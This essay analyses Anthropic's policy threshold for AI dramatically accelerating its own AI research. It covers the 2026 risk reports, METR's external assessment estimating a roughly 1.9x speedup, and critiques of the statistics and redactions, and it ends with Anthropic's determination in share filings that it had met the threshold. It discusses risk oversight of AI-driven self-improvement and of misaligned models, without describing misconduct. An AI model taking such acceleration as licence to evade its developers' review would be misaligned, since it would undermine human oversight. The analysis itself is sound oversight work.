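The policy is less clear about how much AI must contribute. The invented developer's pace rose from 10 index points a year to 20, and would have risen to 14 without AI. If "the rate we'd expect" means the rate expected without AI, the developer must reach 2 × 14 = 28 points and is well short. If it means a projection of the old trend, 20 points are enough, and the developer need only find it plausible that AI caused a substantial part of the increase. The stricter reading fits the grammar of the sentence better. But the separate condition about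 AI's role would then add little, because a developer that had doubled the rate expected without AI would already have shown that AI caused the doubling.

### What follows from crossing it

For this threshold, Anthropic says it will run ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, assess its models' alignment systematically, and improve its attempts to break its own safeguards. The list does not include a pause in training. According to a footnote, it is an overview of commitments made elsewhere in the policy and related documents. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, so some of this work did not depend on crossing the threshold.

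The policy also recommends much harder standards for the whole industry, such as security that could withstand the strongest hostile states and controls that even the chief executive could not get around. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these alone, because if it paused development to meet them while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

One duty depends directly on crossing the threshold. Anthropic must get a full external review of a risk report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer receives the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were justified. The reviewer can publish anything except confidential information.

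The direct benefit of a low number is therefore fairly small, especially since Anthropic has voluntarily invited METR to review its risk reports. The indirect benefit is probably larger, because declaring the threshold crossed would tell regulators, rivals and future shareholders that, by the company's own definition, AI is dramatically speeding up AI development.

Anthropic also makes the decision itself, since its chief executive and responsible scaling officer have the final say on each risk report. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies the officer as Sam McCandlish, a co-founder. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, receive the report afterwards. Anthropic needs their approval only if it relies heavily on comparisons with the risks that other developers already create.

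### Where OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew their lines

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and OpenAI can sustain that pace for several months. Measured by pace alone, Anthropic's threshold is 2x and OpenAI's Critical threshold is 5x. The High level resembles the comparison with a mid-career engineer in OpenAI's small November poll, and the newest internal model won that comparison easily.

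The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to AI progress accelerating substantially from historical rates but gives no number. This makes it equally difficult for an outsider to show that the company has crossed its threshold and for the company to show that it hasn't. Anthropic's factor of 2 is more open to criticism because it is precise enough to dispute.

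### February: a survey of 16 people

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February judged that the company's models did not meet the threshold and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Automated tests no longer helped much with this judgement. Anthropic would have ruled out that Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher if it had scored below 0.6 on one internal set of research tasks, but it scored 0.613.

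Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with better supporting software, become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic wrote that none of them thought the model met the threshold. They gave sensible reasons: the model could not manage a vague, week-long task alone, did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities, and lacked taste. They estimated that AI raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

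But an entry-level replacement is relevant only to the first way of crossing the threshold. The February report covered the second, dramatic acceleration, in one row of a table. Anthropic had estimated how much more compute each older model would have needed to match its successor, and concluded with "low confidence" that progress had been "relatively steady" over the past year or so.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives details of the survey that Anthropic's summary left out. The lowest answer that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 staff had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

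Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the question, but Anthropic still counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review, but dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

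Following up only the high answers can bias the result even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose three people misread the question and answer too high, and three others answer too low for the same reason. A researcher who contacts only the first three will correct their errors but not the others, so the result shifts downwards. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also thought the wording might have influenced people's answers, since the most important question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

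METR's most important objection was to the argument itself. A company could make extremely fast progress without fully automating research if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people still chose the direction. Evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher therefore did little to rule out dramatic acceleration.

METR nevertheless agreed that the catastrophic risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on Opus 4.6 having been publicly available for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The lack of reports is good evidence against full automation, because one of its many users would probably have noticed. It is weaker evidence against acceleration inside Anthropic, which outsiders would not see. METR's agreement covered the danger from one model and its predecessors,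 so it does not confirm that progress at Anthropic had been steady.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, and METR says it wants to move away from such terms. Anthropic used neither the veto nor its right to redact, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made a veto conspicuous. Allowing publication of a review that found Anthropic's evidence inadequate was a real concession.

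### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic no longer described progress as steady. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to the new risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than its Mythos models, but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

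Six months before the August edition, Anthropic had needed only a small survey and some low-confidence plots to support a rating of "very low". The August edition was therefore already a considerable move against the company's interest. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi praised that edition for revealing a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version, considered this more likely to be too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Anthropic has not published that version, so these details depend on a second-hand account. Brinsa also reports that METR used figures from the private text to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and that METR suggested "roughly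 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

If Brinsa's account is right, Anthropic's public statement of "not yet" was defensible but left out what readers most needed to know, which is that the company saw a substantial chance of being wrong. For example, if Anthropic's central estimate was 1.9 and its uncertainty followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure was at least 2 would be about 37%. If Anthropic was right that its estimate erred on the high side, the chance might be nearer 25% or 30%. "Not yet" would be the best guess in either case.

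Anthropic's policy allows it to redact trade secrets and information that could endanger the public. The indicator behind the 1.97 may well qualify for redaction, because it could show rivals which kind of research was moving quickly. The admission that Anthropic might already have passed 2 seems less useful to a rival.

The admission would not by itself have meant that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In the policy, "plausible" applies to the cause of the doubling, while Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling itself. But the word "expect" makes the public statement harder to defend, because a company whose estimate is just below two and rising would normally expect to reach two soon. The policy does not specify how soon the expected doubling must be. If a doubling expected within even the next few months counts, a central estimate of 1.9 in August could be enough to cross the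 threshold.

The report's data may also have been old. Anthropic's policy lets a risk report describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, so the August report, published mid-month, could have used a cut-off as early as mid-July. A month's delay matters a good deal when a company is trying to detect when a changing quantity crosses a threshold.

### September and October: estimates in two system cards

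thezvi reports that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at no less than 1.5x, and that the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7x. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Haiku 5.5」発表 API料金最大90％減、性能も向上* (2026) describes Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, as a small, cheap model for high-volume work such as summarising and sorting text. Few people would look in such a model's documentation for an estimate of how fast the company's best systems are improving.

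| When | Where | What Anthropic concluded |
|---|---|---|
| February | Risk report | Progress "relatively steady", low confidence |
| August | Risk report, public version | Faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Risk report, private version (per Brinsa) | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card (per thezvi) | At least 1.5x |
| October | Haiku 5.5 system card (per thezvi) | About 1.7x |

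The last three rows don't establish a slowdown followed by a partial recovery, because "at least 1.5x" is a lower bound and is consistent with 1.7, 1.97 or 3. The August figure also seems to measure something different. As Benzinga describes it, the August report compared the speed of research with what it would have been without AI. The Haiku figure presumably compared the growth of benchmark scores with that of an earlier period, because thezvi presents METR's later estimate of about 1.9x as the same calculation with newer internal models included. The Haiku ratio would be higher than the August one if extra compute and staff also sped up progress, and lower if the extra research brought diminishing returns.

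A company that is unsure can reasonably publish a lower bound, but a lower bound is not much use for this threshold. Readers need an upper bound to know whether the pace might be above 2.

### When does a number near two count as two?

The choice of baseline can decide the answer even if everyone agrees on the current pace. Suppose a developer gained 12 points a year over three model generations, then 8 points a year over the next three, and now gains 20. If both periods were equally long, its acceleration is 2.0 compared with the average, 2.5 compared with the recent period and about 1.7 compared with the fastest. Anthropic's policy requires the comparison with the fastest period. METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025 for its later estimate. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the rise that followed look larger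 than it was.

The strict baseline keeps a company from declaring the threshold met merely because it has recovered from a bad year. But the fastest of several measured periods is usually fast partly by luck, so this baseline tends to be too high and the measured acceleration too low. The July wording is also harder to satisfy than the February wording, which referred to progress from 2018 to 2024, unless that phrase already meant the fastest stretch of those years.

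The baseline must also exclude periods with significant AI contributions, and Anthropic, which launched its coding agent in February 2025, decides when those began. If AI had already contributed 1 point to a baseline of 10 points a year, the rate without AI would be 9, and a current pace of 20 would be a 2.2-fold acceleration instead of 2.0-fold.

The choice of models matters about as much. According to thezvi, adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to about 1.9x. The threshold refers to AI capabilities in general, not to products on sale, so there is no good reason to leave out internal models the company has already scored. But risk reports need to cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines it could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. A model can therefore affect the true pace for some time before it affects a published figure.

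Rounding matters less than it seems to. The table below assumes a standard error of 0.3, close to what METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (reported by The Indian Express) would imply. The middle column uses the policy's example of a normal year with a 9-fold scaleup.

| Estimated acceleration | Scaleup in one year | Chance that the true acceleration is at least 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 27x | 5% |
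| 1.7 | 42x | 16% |
| 1.9 | 65x | 37% |
| 1.97 | 76x | 46% |
| 2.0 | 81x | 50% |

How sure Anthropic has to be matters much more than the trivial difference between 1.97 and 2.0. If the threshold counts as crossed only when the best estimate reaches 2, none of the first four estimates crosses it. But if it counts as crossed unless the company can be 95% sure that it hasn't been, only the estimate of 1.5 falls narrowly below it.

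Anthropic has used something like the second rule before. In February, it determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating entry-level research in an earlier version of its policy. But Anthropic admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and "more subjective than we would like". So it published the extra risk analysis anyway, as it had promised to do for all frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Under the current policy, a model counts as having crossed the threshold only if Anthropic concludes that it has, so if the company is unsure, the model counts as not having crossed it.

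The cautious rule also has drawbacks. A company that treats every possible crossing as real will sometimes put money and attention into a danger that isn't there, and people may take it less seriously when it announces a real crossing. For this threshold, though, the main automatic consequence is an outside review, which is cheap compared with training a frontier model, so a false alarm does much less harm than a missed crossing.

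In a 5 November post reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much." That is a fair reason not to publish a precise number, but not a good reason to treat the threshold of two as uncrossed, because the harder the pace is to measure, the less confidently anyone can say it is below that level.

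## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

McCandlish was responding to an assessment that METR published the same day. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the speedup. This is the strongest outside check so far on an AI company's account of its own acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold.

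### What METR could see

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to a German version of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, and that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions.

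METR relies on donations and takes no payment for this work. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI companies give METR access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses. It has still publicly criticised Anthropic in its reviews of both the February and the August risk reports.

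Anthropic gave METR much more than test scores. The list that thezvi quotes includes sample tasks, what agents spent on those tasks, internal documents about research that agents had done on their own, and information on which staff were behind which improvements. The staff information is especially useful for working out where the improvements came from. If a handful of new hires had produced most of them, METR might have noticed, whereas an outsider would see only that results were improving.

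Anthropic still controlled part of the evidence. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases the company withheld relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers also spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for METR and giving feedback. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring its acceleration, so it had good reason to work with them. But if they had misunderstood something in their own data, METR could easily have repeated the mistake.

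METR's earlier expectations make its conclusion more credible, because people who expected a doubling would have been more likely to find one in ambiguous data. According to the summary in uncutnews.ch, METR would have found a marked acceleration surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate. Most of the METR staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence, though the team still disagreed considerably.

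### From test scores to 1.9x

METR's main published estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, says Anthropic builds the AECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, combined with Epoch AI's public data. The two datasets are only sparsely linked, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. This doesn't affect a ratio of two slopes on the same index.

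To detect a change of pace, an analyst can fit a line with a bend in it. If t is the time in years since October 2025, with earlier dates negative, the simplest version is

score = a + b × t before October 2025,

score = a + (b + c) × t afterwards.

The earlier slope is b and the current slope is b + c, so

acceleration = (b + c) ÷ b.

If a hypothetical developer's scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, then b = 10, c = 9 and the acceleration is 19/10, or 1.9. METR estimated the same ratio for Anthropic, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

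The interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, which is normal for a ratio with an uncertain denominator. Suppose the analyst is sure of the current slope of 19 points a year but could be wrong by 3 points either way about the earlier slope of 10. The acceleration would be about 1.5 if the earlier slope was 13, and about 2.7 if it was 7. The estimate therefore depends as much on how well METR knows Anthropic's earlier rate of progress as on how well it knows the current rate.

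METR also wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 expresses statistical uncertainty about benchmark scores. The wider range of 1.3 to 3 is METR's judgement of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks, based on all the evidence, including what Anthropic later removed. At 1.3x, Anthropic made as much progress in a year as it previously made in about 16 months, and at 3x, as much as it previously made in three years.

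The choice of October 2025 as the date of the bend is a possible weakness, because the curve visibly steepens there and placing a bend at the most striking point tends to exaggerate the change. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit known for its career advice and podcast, reports that METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with certain models left out. In almost every version, the pace after the bend was still about twice the pace before it. These checks make it unlikely that one odd benchmark or exceptional model produced the result, but they can't rule out a problem that affects all versions, such as an unusually slow period before October 2025.

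### What the unreleased models add

Adding internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to about 1.9x. The internal models matter more than this small change suggests because they help distinguish a lasting increase in pace from a single jump.

The developer's scores used to rise by 10 points a year. The table compares three possibilities after the bend: the scores keep rising at that pace, they keep that pace but jump an extra 5 points in month 6, or they rise twice as fast.

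| Months after the bend | Old pace | One jump of 5 points | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 15 |
| 12 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

The jump and the doubling predict scores that an observer cannot tell apart in month 6 but that differ by 5 points in month 12. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about six months after October 2025. It finished training the three unreleased models between July and October, when the predicted scores start to differ clearly. METR calls these models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express notes that Anthropic uses other codenames internally.

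The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, concluded that the acceleration is visible only when internal models are included. This seriously limits anyone who works from public data, and it means the evidence against a single jump depends on three models that outsiders can't test.

An analyst who adds internal models must also date every model the same way. Suppose a developer improves by a steady 10 points a year and releases each model three months after training ends. If the chart shows older models at their release dates but the newest at the end of its training, a gain that took 12 months will appear to have taken nine. The slope rises to 13.3 points a year, an apparent 1.33x acceleration. METR had enough internal information to avoid this error, but someone who added the three models to a public chart could easily make it.

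### One large training run or a faster pace?

The strongest criticism 80,000 Hours found of the 1.9x figure came from Toby Ord. He argues that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this, he estimates that the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's own numbers make this plausible. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that its best models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year, and that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend. The excess is equal to about five months of progress at the old rate. As a rough check on Ord's argument, a year at 1.9 times the old rate would bring 25.8 points. If the larger run accounts for 5.8 of them, 20 remain, and

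20 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 1.5.

Opus 4.7 also gives Ord some support. Anthropic released it after Mythos Preview, but it was only about one point above the old trend, which is within the margin of error. If AI had sped up all of Anthropic's research, one might expect Opus 4.7 to have benefited too. But it is only one model, and most of the work on it probably came too early to benefit from Mythos.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR and Ord could both be right, though they seem to disagree. Suppose a company increases its training compute ninefold over two years. It could triple compute each year, or keep it level in the first year and then increase it ninefold at once. The average growth is the same, but in the second case nearly all the benefit arrives in one model, and the slope looks steep if it is measured from shortly before that model.

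Comparing the unreleased models' compute and scores could settle this. If they used about as much compute as Mythos and still stayed on the steeper line, a one-off jump would not explain their scores. If each used far more compute than the last, Ord's explanation might apply to all of them. METR saw the compute figures, but readers of its public report can't repeat the comparison.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but the part of its evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair defence of METR, but it doesn't help anyone check the result. Any figure between about 1.4x and 2x seems defensible from the benchmark scores alone, and choosing one near 2x requires trusting METR's reading of evidence it can't show.

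### Was Anthropic just catching up?

Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller compared with other companies' models than with its own past. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up. One reason METR gives for why its estimate could be too high is that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low.

Suppose the industry's best models improve by 12 points a year throughout, while Anthropic's improve by 10 points a year at first and then by 19. Anthropic has accelerated by 1.9x relative to its own past, but its current pace is only about 1.6x the industry's. If it had matched the industry from the start, its acceleration would also have been about 1.6x, so the extra 0.3 comes from its slow start.

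Catching up probably explains more of Anthropic's progress in late 2025 than in autumn 2026. A company that is behind can learn from its rivals' published work or hire people who know their methods. This becomes harder once it is in front, and 80,000 Hours describes the three internal models as better than anything the public has seen. If Anthropic kept up the faster pace after reaching the front, something other than catching up must have contributed.

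METR's other explanation is that Anthropic's rivals prepared their models more for the tests than Anthropic did. The rivals' scores would then overstate their models' abilities more than Anthropic's scores do, making Anthropic's progress look worse by comparison than it was. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced. His conclusion is some evidence for the result because he had expected the opposite, but public data can't confirm the scores of models that Anthropic hasn't released.

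### How much of the acceleration AI caused

In the summary that thezvi quotes, METR attributes "a majority" of the current acceleration to AI and says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. 80,000 Hours gives METR's best guess as about 80% and adds that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

METR argues mostly by elimination. It rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the change. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR does not think they explain why it has lasted. This is more convincing for a breakthrough than for hiring, because the gains from a breakthrough gradually run out, while a company that doubles its staff still has the extra people a year later. METR could check this against headcount data, but readers can't. METR also rules out only training compute. Researchers use compute for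 experiments too, and having more of it could speed up their work without any help from AI.

The causes of a trend can change without any visible change in the trend. Suppose a developer steadily gains an extra 9 points a year. In the first months, 7 of those points come from new staff and better data, and 2 come from AI. A year later, the gains from staff and data have mostly run out, and AI contributes 7. The chart shows a straight line the whole time, although AI's share of the extra progress has risen from 22% to 78%.

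Anthropic gives a similar account of its own history. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that its models had been "a key factor" in sustaining the faster trend. This weakens an argument in the 80,000 Hours account, which notes that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. A model released in October reflects months of earlier research, done with weaker tools, so the first models on the faster trend came too early to have benefited much from the new agents.

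Staff interviews provide more direct evidence. One researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." If this is common, AI affects which discoveries Anthropic makes as well as how quickly its staff write code. But the researcher can't know which of those ideas colleagues would have tried anyway. METR considers the staff reports hard to interpret, including the average of 12x in informal polls.

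Even if the 80% figure is right, "80% of the speed-up" can mean several things. The table shows three possible meanings, each applied to an acceleration of 1.9x.

| Meaning | Calculation | AI's effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds 80% of the extra progress | 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 | 1.72x |
| AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale | 1.9^0.8 | 1.67x |
| AI adds 80% of the extra progress, compared with the pace without AI | 1.9 ÷ 1.18 | 1.61x |

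In the last row, the pace without AI is 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old one. All three results are below 2. The strict reading of Anthropic's threshold requires twice the rate expected without AI, so at 1.18, Anthropic would need an overall acceleration of about 2.4x. That is above METR's estimate but within both of its ranges.

Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and that fully autonomous contributions are rarer, though there are some signs that they will soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's evidence therefore supports a fast partial form of RSI but does not show that Anthropic has reached the full form.

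### What could slow it down

METR looked for limits in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data. It saw no evidence that any of them would significantly block further progress in the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current assessment.

The value of this finding depends on how likely METR was to spot a bottleneck. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that a serious one lies within the next year. If METR would find it 60% of the time, finding none lowers that chance to about 29%. If METR would find it 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 41%. Outsiders have little basis for choosing between these detection rates because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks.

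He nevertheless wrote that there were "no clear bottlenecks in the way", which supports a forecast of rapid progress more strongly than METR's own wording does. 80,000 Hours went further and imagined two years of progress taking six months, then three months, then six weeks. METR thinks there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration and cannot rule out a large increase within six months. But a measured change from 1x to 1.9x does not show that the pace will keep doubling. That would require each improvement in the models to speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

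The type of task is another source of uncertainty. The AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers a grader can verify. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, so progress there may be faster than on messy projects with no clear measure of success, such as choosing research directions, which matters a great deal for RSI.

The index can also miss progress. METR noted that AI's maths scores have not accelerated much, even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. One possible reason is that once a model can answer almost every question on a test, solving much harder problems doesn't raise its score. METR therefore lists the AECI as a possible source of error in both directions. It may exaggerate the acceleration because it concentrates on verifiable tasks, but it has also sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

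### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and did so heavily. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material, to say whether its findings depended significantly on that material, and to freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Under these terms, Anthropic could not quietly weaken METR's main conclusion, for example by changing "around twice" to "somewhat faster". But it could remove evidence that readers needed to test that conclusion, including evidence that would have persuaded a sceptic or shown where METR had misjudged something. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep private.

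METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. According to the summary in uncutnews.ch, the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Publishing the full evidence would probably not have made every expert agree, but other experts could have said which interpretation they found most likely, and METR would have had to answer them.

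McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give rivals "a roadmap for others to go faster." The safety argument is reasonable. If AI proved most useful in one kind of training research, other companies could immediately assign their agents to it. But the argument applies better to methods than to measurements. KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Competitors could learn little from a number like 1.9x about how to match it, though they might learn more from a separate estimate for each area of research.

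The roadmap argument also doesn't justify withholding the evidence from readers who can keep it secret. thezvi accepts the redactions as necessary for the investigation to happen, but wants Congress to ask for the full report. A government office or a second research group could check METR's reasoning in confidence. Until someone does, readers have to trust that Anthropic's internal scores are accurate, that the company did not withhold anything decisive, and that METR interpreted the rest sensibly.

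Later releases could test the claim about pace, though they would provide little evidence of how much of that pace AI had caused. If Anthropic releases models comparable to the three internal ones, outsiders can run them on public benchmarks and see whether their scores fall on the steeper line. In the invented example, the gap between the scores expected from a doubled pace and from a single jump grows by 5 points every six months, so the two explanations should become easier to tell apart.

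### Had Anthropic already crossed its threshold?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the report answered this question. The day after the report came out, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have already been crossed. She was speaking for herself and had not worked on the project or seen the unredacted version.

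She argues that the policy's test is whether progress has doubled and whether AI is a plausible cause, and that METR estimated roughly twice the earlier pace and attributed most of the increase to AI. The best estimate of 1.9x is slightly below 2x, but an acceleration that is still growing would soon pass 2x, and the policy includes the word "expect".

METR's companion review of the August risk report was more cautious. Although METR called a crossing by 15 July plausible, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not happened by then. This doesn't contradict Cotra, because she was judging three months later, after Anthropic had finished training three more models.

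The baseline is a better reason for doubt, because METR used Anthropic's average earlier pace rather than its fastest. If the fastest stretch was 15% quicker than the average, using it as the baseline would lower the 1.9x to about 1.65x. Cotra's conclusion would then depend on what Anthropic expected to happen next, which outsiders couldn't see.

### Anthropic changes its answer

Anthropic answered in its share offering documents. Zinner, who writes his newsletter with an AI co-author, compared three versions of the filing with the company's other statements. 80,000 Hours also reports the final change.

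| Date (2026) | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to identify one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
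| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

In the final version, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The determination is consistent with the system card from the day before, because Anthropic judged only Mythos 5.2 there.

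It's unclear how much METR's report influenced the decision. On 2 November, three days before METR published its findings, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the threshold. But METR had finished its assessment by then and had worked closely with Anthropic's staff. The company may have reached the same conclusion from the same data, or realised that the doubling would be hard to deny once the report came out. In either case, the doubling was easier to admit after METR had published an estimate of around 2x than it would have been in August.

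The admission appeared in an unusual place, an amendment to the share offering's paperwork, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. The amendment also gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share for an offering that could raise up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The statement carries some weight because a company faces legal liability if it misleads investors. But investors may also take it as good news about the product, so it is not purely an admission against interest.

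Using expectations is sensible in principle. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. Suppose a developer's pace doubles from 10 to 20 points a year, and individual models typically score up to 3 points above or below the trend. After three months, the doubling has added only 2.5 points, which could easily be chance. After six months it has added 5, so a company that waits for clear benchmark evidence will notice the change only after about half a year at the faster pace.

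Outsiders can't check an expectation until it comes true or fails. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Zinner points out that METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not communicate because of Anthropic's redactions. The public therefore can't see the numbers that led Anthropic to expect to meet the threshold's conditions.

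The practical consequences were also unclear. Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications". The policy only recommends that the industry as a whole have security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers, and Anthropic's own plans for this stage are less demanding. 80,000 Hours believes Anthropic promised that higher level of security and wants the company to keep its promise.

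The duty to commission a full external review may not apply yet either. It depends on a risk report covering a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its determination on models it had not yet built or described. The company could therefore accept that it had reached dramatic acceleration and still argue that no existing model triggers the review, though it is free to commission one anyway.

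McCandlish had said that Anthropic's own analysis would follow "in the coming weeks" and would describe new steps to strengthen safety and security. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic promised more information on its overall acceleration. To justify the determination, Anthropic's analysis would need to include at least the expected pace, the baseline and the date by which it expects the doubling. METR has seen some of the forecasts and could say whether they support Anthropic's conclusion, although the terms of the assessment would allow Anthropic to redact the reasons.

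## Commentators who judged the pace from outside

Before METR published its report on Anthropic in November 2026, outsiders had to judge the pace of AI progress from public test scores and whatever the companies chose to release. If METR is right, several of those who gave a number for AI's contribution set it too low, including some known for expecting fast progress.

METR's headline figure of 1.9x covers every cause of Anthropic's acceleration, so it is the wrong one to judge them by. If AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, AI alone multiplied the pace by roughly 1.6 to 1.7.

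### Todd's estimate in May

In his May 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, looked at benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, surveys of researchers and the rental price of chips. He saw signs of an acceleration driven by Anthropic but thought it was too early to be sure.

Todd doubted that AI had caused it. Anthropic's staff had reported producing 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, but he knew that developers in a METR trial had overestimated their gains. He preferred an estimate of 1.6x from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Because research also needs compute, Todd thought this would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2x.

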